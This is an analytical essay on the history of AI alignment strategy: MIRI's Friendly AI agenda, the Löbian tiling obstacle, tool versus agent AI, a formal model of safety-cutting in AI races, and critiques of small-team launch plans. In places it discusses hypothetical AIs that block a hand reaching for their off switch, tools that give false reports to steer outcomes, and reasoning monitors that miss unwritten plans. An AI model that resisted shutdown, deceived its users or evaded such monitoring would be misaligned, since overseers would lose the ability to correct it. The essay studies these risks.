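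Steinhardt first proposed a program that checks an input every thousand steps and halts if it reads a one. Yudkowsky objected that this describes the machine the mind runs on, and that the mind would build itself another machine without that feature as soon as it could. Steinhardt then proposed an AI that builds the highest stack it can, subject to the condition that it always shuts down when a certain light goes on. Yudkowsky asked what it would do if it saw a hand reaching for the switch. Steinhardt agreed that it would block the hand. The condition applies only once the light is on, and keeping the light off lets the AI build a higher stack. Steinhardt thought the full problem was real but depended on several others that researchers should solve first. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong addressed this problem in *Corrigibility*, a 2014 MIRI technical report.

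If Yudkowsky was right on all these points, good behavior in tests could not justify launching an AI, and developers would need some other basis for confidence. He had taken this position years earlier in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, where he wrote that only a rule not to proceed until he knew the ground was safe could have saved his younger self. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, objected in the comments that someone who tries to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design will probably miss important things. He also expected the theory to take longer than the first powerful AGI, so a project that waited for the theory would come second. Another reader replied that there is no point in building AGI sooner by leaving out what makes it worth building. That is a good reason not to rush one's own project, but it does not slow down anyone else's.

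### Can anyone fit safety to a finished system?

Yudkowsky guessed that 10% of the work on a Friendly AI would go into specifying its goals and 90% into building the rest so that those goals kept working as the AI improved itself. He argued that a designer who starts with a Friendly architecture will find many places in it where almost any method will do. Starting with whatever methods work and then trying to add a Friendly architecture leaves the designer in a much worse position, because he might be able to save some of the parts but probably not the whole system.

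Amodei asked Yudkowsky about a hypothetical Google vision system that was about as good as the human visual cortex. The system would be statistical, and nobody could see exactly how it classified things. Amodei wanted to know whether it would already be unsafe to put inside a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky said he was basically happy with it, provided that programmers understood the learning algorithm and the module only formed beliefs. He was more nervous about learned components that choose actions, and most nervous about those that choose how the system modifies itself. As an example, he imagined a procedure that mutates policies, runs them in simulation and keeps whichever worked best the last thousand times. If its output also controlled self-modification, he thought people might get something useful out of it with another fifty years of research, but it scared him.

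So Yudkowsky's own standard partly justified Amodei's doubt about opaque components. They disagreed about which parts of a mind could safely be opaque and how much of an AI those parts would make up.

Steinhardt questioned whether there was a sharp line between adding safety early and adding it late. He described a sliding scale, where the more technical work researchers do on safety, the later in development someone can add it. Building safety in from the start takes the least technical work but much more outreach, because the builders have to agree to it from the beginning. This matters for MIRI's plan because, if enough research made it possible to add safety near the end, a group with good results and no AI of its own could still make the difference.

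One possible shortcut was to let a capable AI work out what people want. Steinhardt expected an AI to form a concept of people's actual desires, if only to predict what they would do, but nothing would make it act on that concept. Yudkowsky doubted that it would form the right one, because an AI that predicts people has to learn what makes them say yes, including every way of fooling them. For example, people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. A paperclip maximizer would certainly learn this, but it would have no reason to consider what people would want without this quirk, which he thought was one of the first things a Friendly AI should consider.

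Later in the conversation, Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out much easier than he expected, it would be because people could see into an AI's workings more easily than he thought. Amodei called this the linchpin of the debate. Yudkowsky thought researchers in the field first look for algorithms that perform well and then try to understand them, and if understanding is hard, they give up and use the algorithm anyway. Steinhardt thought performance and understanding were more closely linked than that, since nobody can debug a system without some idea of how it works.

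### MIRI's research agenda

MIRI turned this outlook into a research program in 2014. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wrote that developers must be able to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specify good goals, and ensure that the agent helps them correct its inevitable flaws. Given the stakes, they thought extensive testing and a gut feeling that the system would keep working were not enough. They wanted a formal understanding of the problem the system is meant to solve and why it should be expected to solve it.

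Bird and Layzell, for example, used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator. The algorithm used the tracks on the circuit board as a crude radio and picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. It would never have found that solution in a simulation that contained only the features its makers considered relevant. A superintelligence would have many more unexpected solutions like this available to it.

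Their model of what theory can do came from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game, because no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves and replies. Nobody can build the whole tree, but the idea tells programmers what a practical chess program is approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same kind of foundation for general intelligence. They listed six topics:

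- **Realistic world-models.** How should an agent learn about a world that contains the agent? The standard theory puts a wall between them, so an ideal agent might drop an anvil on its own head without expecting to be affected.
- **Decision theory.** What would happen if an agent did something that it will not in fact do? Suppose that two identical programs each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. They are bound to choose alike, but reasoning that follows only physical causes tells both to betray.
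- **Logical uncertainty.** How confident should an agent be about a mathematical claim that it has no time to check?
- **Vingean reflection.** How can an agent reason reliably about another that is smarter than itself, such as its own successor?
- **Error tolerance.** How can designers remove an agent's incentive to deceive them or resist correction?
- **Value learning.** How can an agent learn what it ought to value, if nobody can write that down?

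Soares and Fallenstein expected early AIs to do much of the later work, so their agenda focused on solving in advance the problems that people could not safely hand over to those AIs. An automated engineer with poor vision could still improve computer vision, because it would have a reason to see better. But if an AI has reasons to deceive people, nobody can trust it to work out how to build AIs that don't have such reasons.

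*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* is slightly more modest about the order of work than the version it revised. The first version said that for safety-critical applications it is crucial that "the theory come first", while the revised version says this only of "certain theoretical insights". The chess analogy supports the weaker wording better, because Shannon had the rules of chess and a definition of checkmate to start from, and no one had anything comparable for a good future.

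### The Löbian obstacle

An agent "tiles" when it builds a similar or slightly better agent, which builds another in turn, like a repeating pattern on a floor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* asks how the original agent can trust that its descendants will keep its goals. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a simple version of this problem in 2013 and found that a theorem about arithmetic was an obstacle.

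Let T be a formal system, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Agent A takes an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build agent B, which is faster but follows exactly the same rule and uses the same T. A could reason as follows:

1. B's code shows that B takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whenever T proves that an action is safe, it is safe.
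3. Therefore, every action that B takes is safe, and A may build B.

A can establish the first step by reading the code. The second looks trivial, since A relies on T's proofs every time it acts. But by its own rule, A has to prove the second step in T. This is where Löb's theorem gets in the way. Write □φ for "T proves φ". The theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, is:

If T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.

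T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when T already proves φ. This follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose that T proves this statement, written □φ → φ, and that we add "φ is false" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged system then proves that T does not prove φ, which amounts to proving that T together with "φ is false" is consistent. The enlarged system has therefore proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it is inconsistent. This means that "φ is false" contradicts T, so T proves φ.

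Let φ be "this action of B's is safe". A can prove the second step for that action only if it can already prove that the action is safe. A would have to do this in advance for everything B might do, but the point of building B was to find good actions that A could not find. A also cannot adopt the second step as a general rule inside T, because the rule would cover false statements such as 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove 0 = 1, and from that everything else, including that every action is safe.

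A could use a stronger system than B does. Let T₁ be T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true. An agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T, but not one that uses T₁. An agent that starts ten levels above T can have ten generations of descendants, each with a weaker system than its parent, and then the line ends. MIRI was thinking about a billion self-modifications. In 2013, Fallenstein described an endless sequence of sound theories, each of which proves the next one consistent, so the line need not end, but each generation's system is still weaker than the last.

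A reader of *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* proposed that A should only check that its successor B follows the rule, without trying to prove that the rule leads to safe actions. This would let A build B, but the reader recognized that it would also prevent the agents from ever improving their basic logic. A would also judge its successors by a different standard from the one it applies to its other actions. Yudkowsky found Paul Christiano's work on probabilistic logic more promising. It suggests that such paradoxes come from demanding infinite precision, so an agent that settled for being almost certain might avoid them.

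Less depended on overcoming this obstacle than outsiders supposed. Yudkowsky told Steinhardt that an eventual theory of AI might avoid it altogether. He valued the problem because it was a crisp example of something nobody knew how to do, and because it was so hard to find any part of Friendly AI that other people could work on. Steinhardt had heard him say several times that it was not a big obstacle and had taken this to mean that it was a small one. It is reasonable to choose a first problem because it is crisp, but even a complete solution to such a problem might have brought a safe launch no closer. Steinhardt was much more excited about how an AI could acquire somebody else's goals.

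### Karnofsky's tool AI

MIRI's agenda is about agents. The year before the meeting, Karnofsky had asked why a powerful AI had to be an agent in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which explained why GiveWell did not recommend SI to donors. He also had a more basic objection to working from theory. Even if SI had a formal argument that its AI was Friendly, and a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked it, he put the chance of a disaster above 90%. He argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback along the way, and that SI proposed to place "the world's largest bet" on an untested theory.

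Karnofsky's alternative was software like Google Maps, which scores many possible routes and displays the best one for the user to follow or ignore. Such a tool would calculate the best action just as an agent would, but explain the result instead of carrying it out. Karnofsky thought it would have no overall goal that gave it a reason to trick anyone. He also thought that almost all software already worked this way, and that people could use a powerful tool to solve Friendliness, making any earlier theory unnecessary.

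*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints his answers to some obvious objections. He argued that a tool could take part in self-improvement that stopped after a fixed number of rounds and produced another tool. Some people had told him that somebody would build an agent anyway, to gain power before others did. Karnofsky thought that anyone so reckless would also ignore Friendliness theory, so the remedy was security.

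Yudkowsky responded in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a short program that predicts the result of every possible action, scores the results and reports the highest-scoring one. Yudkowsky listed four things the sketch leaves unexplained: how the program understands what the user wants, predicts consequences, finds good plans without trying them all, and explains its choice to a person. An agent's designers would face the same hard problems, so he thought building a tool would need mostly the same people.

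Yudkowsky worried in particular about the explanations such a tool would give. Suppose it recommends a DNA sequence and says the resulting protein will cure cancer. Nobody can check how the protein will fold, so the user has to trust the answer. The designers could tell the tool to prefer plans that people understand, but then its choices would depend on how people react. If it scores reports by how accurate the user's expectations turn out to be, it may pick a prediction that comes true because the user believed it. If it scores them by how good the outcome is, it may pick a false report that leads to a good outcome. Yudkowsky called the instruction to only make suggestions "just more English", since nobody had turned it into mathematics.

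He also denied that most software gives advice. A computer reallocates memory and a car adjusts its fuel mix without the owner having to approve each change.

At the 2013 meeting, he thought an AI without goals was possible, but guessed that it would take fifty years longer to develop than a Friendly one because it could not help design itself. Karnofsky considered Friendly AI so hard that people had almost no chance of building it without better tools, and he thought the right place to work on it was a laboratory with an AI they could experiment on.

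Both were partly right. The chatbots of the early 2020s were rather like Karnofsky's tools, in that they answered questions and people decided what to do with the answers. Developers then gave the same models access to browsers, email and command lines, because users wanted the work done. In 2012, a system administrator commenting on Karnofsky's post had described the same progression in his own job. He would write a program that answered a question, then let it act by itself once it had proved reliable.

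### What trained systems did to the premise

During the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky said that neural networks were still around but had lost, and Steinhardt told him they were the hottest thing in the field. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, and nobody derived them from a theory of agents. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a network predicts text well, then train it further on examples of good behavior, ratings of its answers and tasks with checkable solutions. No one writes down a utility function, and no one can read the finished system's goals from its numbers. MIRI responded to the trend with a second agenda (Taylor et al., 2016), which covered eight research areas for advanced machine learning. It later concluded that its research would not succeed in time.

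In practice, developers work on alignment during and after training, somewhere in the middle of Steinhardt's scale. The whole trained system chooses actions, so it belongs with the components that made Yudkowsky nervous. The opaque part is also far more than a vision module. But language models have learned many human concepts from text, including moral ones, much as Steinhardt predicted. As he also said, whether those concepts reliably govern what the models do is a separate question.

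Training does not remove the problem of context change, because developers can test a model only in conditions they arrange, and users then use it in different ones. But Yudkowsky's argument also assumes that nobody can repair the failure that matters. When a current model misbehaves, its developers can still withdraw or retrain it.

That helps only if people notice the misbehavior. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers monitor the text for signs of bad intentions. This works only as long as the reasoning that matters appears in the text, so it would miss a plan that a model worked out without writing it down.

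The other hope is to look inside the model, which Amodei had called the linchpin. If developers could read a model's goals directly, they would not have to infer them from its behavior, and much of Yudkowsky's case against testing would no longer apply. Nobody can do this yet, so the evidence from trained systems has not settled the argument in Amodei's favor.

Yudkowsky's worry about self-modification has had the least testing. Today, people decide when to train a new model and can compare it with the old one before releasing it. The models do not rewrite themselves a billion times. But developers also use each generation to help write the code and training data for the next, with no proof that the goals they intended will carry over. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a later call for help with tiling agents, preferred to study systems whose learning algorithm stays fixed while everything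 they learn can change. That is closer to how developers build AI now, and it avoids the hardest part of the Löbian problem as long as people leave the algorithm unchanged.

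## Who would build it, and how big a lead would they need?

The second bridging premise is that a careful team could get ahead of everyone else and stay ahead. If safety has to go into the design from the beginning, a team that is already careful must build the first superintelligence. MIRI was more certain of this than of who would be on that team.

### From "us" to "as necessary"

In a video from about 2011, which a commenter on *relitigating the race to build friendly ai* transcribed, Yudkowsky described his job as working out how to build a Friendly AI and then building it. Someone had to do it, he said, and that someone "is us". SIAI's formal mission had already become less direct. In 2000 it was to create a Friendly, self-improving AI, but by 2010 it was to develop the theory of safe self-improving AI and otherwise improve humanity's chances of surviving future technology.

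In a footnote to MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), Muehlhauser wrote that Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI creating Friendly AI, "or at least, a functional equivalent", but that he himself was less confident this was MIRI's best course. When they revised the bylaws in early 2013, they compromised by agreeing that MIRI would do research, raise awareness, give advice and, "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals". Muehlhauser hoped MIRI would never need to build one, and added that few people gave a nonprofit much chance of being first. He worried that the world's elites would ignore the problem until AI was only a few decades away, which would leave too little time for the mathematics.

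In October 2013, Yudkowsky still talked as if MIRI would build Friendly AI itself. Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* records him saying that civilization was not handling Friendliness by itself, "so our mission: just go do it". He meant that MIRI should gather people who could map the theoretical problems, and find the money to pay them. But he accepted that another group could build the AI instead.

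Muehlhauser told Wei Dai in the same year that MIRI's value probably lay elsewhere. He would rather have an AI with 120 points of safety effort in it than one with 40, whoever built it. Dai was not sure that more safety effort was always better, because a nearly Friendly AI might be worse than an indifferent one. A small error in a good set of goals could produce an AI whose goals call for people to exist and suffer. Muehlhauser said he had come to accept this point.

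People who were close to MIRI still disagree about what it planned. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade. In 2025 he recalled that MIRI's strategy was to make technical progress, create a research field and improve the judgment of key decision makers. He objected to Dai's statement that MIRI had planned to build an AI to "take over the world", and Dai changed the wording to a "world-altering" AI. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, found Muehlhauser's footnote, which supports Dai's account of the earlier period.

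A group that builds AGI itself needs a lead, whereas a group that supplies theory has to persuade whoever is ahead. The most hopeful argument for a small builder was that MIRI and its allies might attract a surprisingly large share of the people with both philosophical and mathematical ability, because hedge funds, the NSA and Google do not select for philosophical ability. This could give them a lead only if AGI mainly required such people. If the easiest route was the kludge that Muehlhauser expected, staff and computing power would matter more, and MIRI could not compete on either.

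### Measuring a lead against a takeoff

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the gap between the leading project and the next with the length of the takeoff. If projects are months to years apart, as in past technology races, and takeoff lasts days, the leader will usually finish its takeoff before the second project begins one. If takeoff lasts decades, several projects will go through it together. A takeoff of months or a few years could lead to either outcome, depending on how fast ideas spread and whether a large lead makes it easier to stay ahead. Bostrom thought an AI might keep its lead better than a human organization does, since its parts need not have interests of their own or leak its secrets.

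The atomic bomb shows that a lead of several years is not always decisive. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States. In the discussion that Grace led, one participant suggested that the Americans could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year. Another doubted it, since the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Grace added that even if the bombing had worked for the United States, which was already a large part of the world, a small group could hardly have done the same.

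Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, estimated that a small group with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Another participant replied that the group wouldn't have to outproduce the world if it could overpower the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal faster than the economy grew. Christiano answered that a 1,000-fold increase would still leave the group smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, so governments would be more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm would be to seize theirs.

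Bostrom thought that a successful AI project might be quite small if most of the necessary insights were already public and it only had to supply the last one. But a government that expected an intelligence explosion would want to monitor the leading projects or take them over. It would easily find large projects but might miss a small one that had been secret from the start. Bostrom therefore distinguished the people who work on a project from the people who control it, since a careful team could finish first and still not get to decide what to do with the result.

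All this concerns any leader. A careful one also has to spend some of its lead on safety. Let G be its lead over the next project, S the extra time that safety takes and D the length of the takeoff. It needs:

G > S + D

A team with a 24-month lead can spend six extra months on safety work and one month on takeoff, with 17 months to spare. If the safety work takes 30 extra months, the team loses even if takeoff is instantaneous. A fast takeoff makes a lead more valuable but does not speed up alignment, so a person can accept the whole classical argument about takeoff and still expect a careless project to win.

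### A model of the race

The inequality treats S as fixed, but teams can choose to do less safety work. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled that choice with five quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ.
- μ is how much capability matters compared with cutting corners.
- s is the level of safety that a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
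- e is enmity, or how much a team minds another team's success.

Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner builds a successful AI with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, so it does not care who succeeds when e is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

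Take two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1, and suppose that neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both choose the same s, each wins half the time. When one of them cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But it also adds a 0.01 risk of disaster to the wins it would have had anyway, which are 1/n of all cases. The gain and the loss balance when:

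s = μ/(en)

Here that is 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. If μ is at least as large as en, teams take every precaution.

When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut safety the most, because they have little hope of winning otherwise. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1.

When every team has full information, only the gap Δ between the two best teams matters. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team must choose a level at least Δ lower to overtake it. Overtaking is worth almost s − Δ to the second team, and staying behind is worth s(1 − e). These are equal when s = Δ/e, so if the leader chooses a higher safety level than that, the second team will overtake it.

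The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Same, but five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Same as the first, but e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Same as the first, but μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually raise the risk, and less enmity between teams always lowers it. The exception to the first rule occurs when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. Extra teams then make it less likely that the winner is a weak team that took risks. For example, with enmity e = 0.5 and the importance of capability μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

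Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's progress. They thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. AI companies now publish test scores for each new model, so the column on the right is probably a better guide to the present.

That column also gives one answer to how big a lead a team needs. The leader can take every precaution only if its lead, Δ, is at least as large as the enmity, e. At maximum enmity (e = 1), it must be ahead by as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution. If it is ahead by only 0.3 at that level of enmity, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If e were also 0.3, the same lead would let it take every precaution.

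The model simplifies the race by assuming that all teams have the same enmity, that they agree about how dangerous each shortcut is, and that precautions only slow a team down. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper, one participant objected that an AI may need to be safe in some respects to work in the real world at all, and another suggested adding a government regulator. From MIRI's point of view, the model is also too optimistic, because it assumes that somebody has already solved alignment and that any team can have total safety if it accepts the delay of applying the solution.

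These teams all weigh safety against winning in the same way, so none of them represents MIRI's careful team. Suppose that in the first case, where nobody knows any team's capability, one of the two teams is replaced with one that always keeps every precaution. If the other team knows this, it can win without cutting as many precautions, and its best safety level rises from 0.5 to about 0.82. The risk of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%, even though the careful team wins only a third of the time. But if the careful team joins as a third competitor, the original two still compete with each other. The careful team then wins less than 4% of the time, and the risk stays at about 50%. On these assumptions, making an existing leader careful lowers the risk much more than starting a careful rival.

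Even a team with good intentions is under pressure to cut corners. Suppose a team wants only that somebody builds a safe AI, and its one rival has settled on a safety level of 0.5, meaning a 50% risk of disaster if the rival wins. The team does best with a safety level of about 0.83, accepting a 17% risk of causing the disaster itself in order to beat the rival. If it has misjudged the rival, and the rival is just as careful, beating it does not reduce the risk of disaster.

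### Sharing the prize

Nobody can do much about μ, which depends on the technology. Armstrong and colleagues thought people could lower enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging their projects. They noted that secrecy, which keeps rivals ignorant of one another's progress, also makes trust harder to build.

Bostrom made a broader case for collaboration in *Superintelligence*, which Grace's reading group discussed in *Superintelligence 28*. If several projects are close together and the first to succeed gets most of the benefit, each has a reason to give up safety for speed. Projects that work together can go more slowly and share what they learn about safety, and they are less likely to come into open conflict.

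Competitors can also agree to share the benefits. Bostrom thought this should be easier than it sounds, because a very small fraction of an enormous fortune would give most people most of what they would want from the whole. Sharing lowers e in the race model. If the losers expect to get 80% of what they would have had by winning, e is 0.2, and a lead of 0.2 is enough for full safety. Bostrom also proposed a common good principle, that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. The best time to agree on this is early, while nobody knows who will be ahead, but few people think an agreement is worthwhile at that stage.

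A promise to share makes rivals less hostile only if they believe it. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international authority. According to one of Grace's participants, the Soviet Union refused because the communist countries would have been outvoted. Another participant thought an agreement on AI would be easier to cheat on than one on nuclear weapons. A country that leaves a nuclear agreement has to build reactors and find fissile material, but one that leaves a joint AI project might only have to steal some thumb drives. The difference is smaller for AI systems that need huge data centers, though a country that steals a trained model avoids the cost of training it.

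### What would make a team good enough?

By 2017 MIRI had a name for the team it wanted. An operationally adequate project was one link in a longer chain of steps, which ended with a limited AGI that would keep others from building a dangerous one. That November, an AI researcher asked Yudkowsky what such a project would look like. He answered with six qualities and described several levels of each. These are the lowest level and the one he considered adequate:

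| Quality | Token | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | The people in charge do not oppose alignment or want an AGI in every household | Everyone up to the board understands how hard and dangerous alignment is |
| Research closure | Researchers may keep a discovery secret, at some personal cost | Everyone agrees to secrecy, and people learn only what they need to know |
| Operational security | Strangers cannot wander through the building | A major government could not quietly steal the code without an unusual effort |
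| Common good commitment | Nobody talks openly about becoming a dictator | The leaders commit to something like humanity's idealized wishes, and put not destroying humanity first |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely see that an AI will not simply obey them | A technical lead who can invent deep safety measures has almost unlimited influence |
| Resources | Enough money, talent and computing power to attract more | A two-year lead over everyone else |

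Two years falls within the range of gaps that Bostrom found between past projects. Yudkowsky wanted a lead that long because he expected a dangerous period of at least a year, which makes S at least 12 months in the earlier inequality. During that period, the team could not yet safely use its AGI for even the smallest act that would protect the world, but anyone who removed the safeguards and ran the system at full power could destroy the world at once.

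This is why Yudkowsky emphasized secrecy. If the code leaked during that year, he expected the world to end. Even if only the main ideas leaked, he thought a rival might need just a tenth of the labor to build an unaligned version. A careful team would therefore lose its lead if its secrets got out. The need for secrecy counts against the mergers that Armstrong and colleagues recommended, since Yudkowsky warned that merging a closed project with an open one produces an open organization with a closed room in it.

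The commitment to the common good was important because he assumed that the operators of the first AGI would have to keep everyone else from using AGI freely, and would therefore hold a veto over what humanity did with it. If they used that veto to deny rights to digital minds, for instance, he thought the result could be much worse than a universe of paperclips.

Yudkowsky said that no existing project came close to meeting these standards. He thought DeepMind was the obvious candidate based on its resources, but that it would need to change in most other respects. He considered OpenAI further behind, though he thought its safety research was better. He also described a single worldwide project with ten extra years for alignment, but told people not to try to create it because the attempt would probably produce another dangerous competitor.

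If a project had an even chance of reaching each of the six standards, independently of the others, it would reach all six less than 2% of the time. Real projects would do somewhat better, since good leaders tend to get several things right together. But Yudkowsky thought that people without the alignment mindset often cannot tell who has it. He wrote that in practice a new project would essentially have to trust him or Nate Soares, and he named Christiano as the only other person doing comparable work. If he was right, almost nobody outside the project could check whether it was adequate, so a government or donor would have to rely on the project's own assurances.

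### Wei Dai's objections

Dai had opposed the plan long before these standards existed. In 2004 he suggested that SIAI might do more good by drawing attention to the dangers of unsafe AI and preparing to enhance human intelligence. Over the next two decades, he shifted from criticizing the choice of project to criticizing the idea that any small team could know when it was ready.

In defense, Carl Shulman had argued that a small team would be able to stop, abandoning any design it could not show was safe. Yudkowsky called this "halt, melt, and catch fire". Dai quotes this argument in *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame* (2013) and asks how the team would show that a design was safe. A Friendly AI depends on many philosophical assumptions, some of which it might fix forever. Philosophers have made progress on many questions but have settled almost none of the important ones. Judging by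 that record, Dai thought a team that insisted on very high standards of proof would never launch.

One reader replied that philosophy's record looks worse than it is, because people stop calling a problem philosophical once someone has solved it. Dai answered that people could check the solutions to most of those problems with a proof or an experiment, and he saw no such check for the problems that a Friendly AI raises. Yudkowsky expected the true answers to fit on a page or less once people had cleared up their confusion. Dai pointed out that a short answer can still be hard to find, as with the famous question in computer science of whether P equals NP, which has a yes or no answer.

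Yudkowsky also denied that other philosophers' failures were much evidence about his own chances, because they worked so differently from him. A failure by someone like the philosopher Gary Drescher, who had reached the same view of free will, would have worried him. Dai replied that he was afraid Yudkowsky would get the philosophical problems wrong "while thinking that you've solved them correctly", not that he would fail and waste his donors' money. The people who first proposed utilitarianism and Bayesian decision theory had missed problems with those theories that others found later. Yudkowsky had said that he had solved metaethics, the question of what moral claims mean and what could make them true, and Dai had already written several posts explaining why he disagreed.

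Christiano questioned whether a team had to solve such problems. It could instead build an AI that pursued what people would want if they had thought for longer, or one that left them in control to decide later. He argued that there are usually many ways to do something, so it would be odd if every one required an impossible step. Dai replied that "thought longer" and "in control" raise hard questions too. He also expected less patient developers to get ahead of anyone who took the time to preserve human control. Christiano's argument is a good answer to the claim that a team must settle philosophy before it launches, but it doesn't remove the danger of a hidden mistake, because a team can also be wrong about whether people are still in control.

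*Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* restates the case in five points. Dai argues that MIRI was relying on its own controversial metaethics, and that a small team was unlikely to find every safety problem, including those that are hard to recognize or explain. Success would have given a small group the power to alter or destroy the world, and most people would not have agreed to this if they had understood it. Dai also argues that the plan encouraged others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race.

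The second point leads to a dilemma. Even if alignment was easy, a small team could not be sure enough of that to justify a launch. A cautious team would never launch, so its plan was pointless, and a team that launched anyway was reckless. Dai said he would be more comfortable if thousands of first-rate researchers had examined the design in the open for years, though he would still worry about unknown problems. But a team that relies on speed and secrecy to protect its lead cannot ask for the review it would need to find its mistakes.

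On consent, Dai cited the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for nobody to build superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. Bostrom's common good principle does not meet this requirement, because a group can intend to benefit everyone and still impose a risk that most people would have refused.

### Would anyone else do better?

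Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, wrote a reply to Dai that he described as three quarters honest opinion and one quarter devil's advocacy. He agreed that the first four points described terrible features of the plan, but attributed them to the world's situation. He expected someone to build superintelligence eventually, because he thought it required ideas more than computing power. He argued that a large international project would still have to choose a metaethics, and would still miss hidden problems and put a few people in reach of enormous power. If it waited for worldwide agreement, somebody else would build the AI in the meantime. He expected such a project to do no better than the MIRI of 2010, and probably much worse.

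In Byrnes's view, MIRI had always argued that its plan was very bad and the alternatives were even worse. To refute that, a critic has to name a better plan. This is a fair demand, and Dai answered it with his old proposal to delay AI and produce more people of exceptional ability. But Byrnes's defense depends on the third bridging premise, that stopping everyone is not feasible. If governments could prevent superintelligence for several decades, they could use the time for the open review that Dai had in mind.

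Another commenter objected to the dilemma on the grounds that a team can try to solve alignment without deciding in advance to launch. If the team finds a solution, it uses that solution to end the danger, and "if you don't solve it you don't build it". Habryka thought MIRI's history supported Shulman's prediction, since MIRI had changed course after concluding that its confidential research would not work.

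This is some evidence that the team could stop, but it was an easy case, because everyone could see that the research was far from producing an AI. Dai considered this lucky. He thought that if the ideas had almost worked, MIRI would have had a high chance of destroying the world. Years earlier, he had asked Yudkowsky how the rest of the team would catch Yudkowsky's mistakes if he was its only philosopher. The question matters because a person who is wrong and confident won't see a reason to stop.

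The ability to decline also protects the world less when several teams have it. If each of five teams has a 10% chance of mistaking a fatal design for a safe one, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is about 41%. The team that launches first is then likely to be the one that overestimated its design the most, and the other four may have been right to wait. Each team may also believe its rivals are more reckless, which gives it a reason to accept weaker evidence and launch sooner. Dai made a similar objection to the rule that one should build AGI if somebody else is going to build it anyway. People tend to think of themselves as careful and good and of others as reckless, so many teams would conclude that the rule applied to them.

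## What was the first aligned AI supposed to do?

A team that had solved alignment and kept its lead would still have had to decide what its AI should do. SIAI's early answer was to put the AI in charge of the future on humanity's behalf. By 2017, MIRI expected success to come from an AI whose one limited job was to do just enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI, and it wanted to leave the larger questions to people.

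### The sovereign and its instructions

A sovereign AI acts on its own judgment across the whole world in pursuit of a general conception of the good. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) described the conception he would give it. He did so somewhat reluctantly, since he thought people liked arguing about an AI's morals because it was easier than the engineering. He compared this to planning the party after a revolution that nobody had won yet. But he also thought a project could get everything else right and still fail at this last step, as most successful revolutions had.

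The proposal starts from the difference between what a person asks for and what he wants. Yudkowsky imagined a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has followed his instructions without helping him. Fred's volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

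Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the same idea to all of humanity and to much larger gaps. It is what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. Each condition has its own purpose:

- Knowing more corrects mistakes of fact, like Fred's about the box.
- Thinking faster corrects poor plans. Somebody who means to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a much simpler way after another week's thought.
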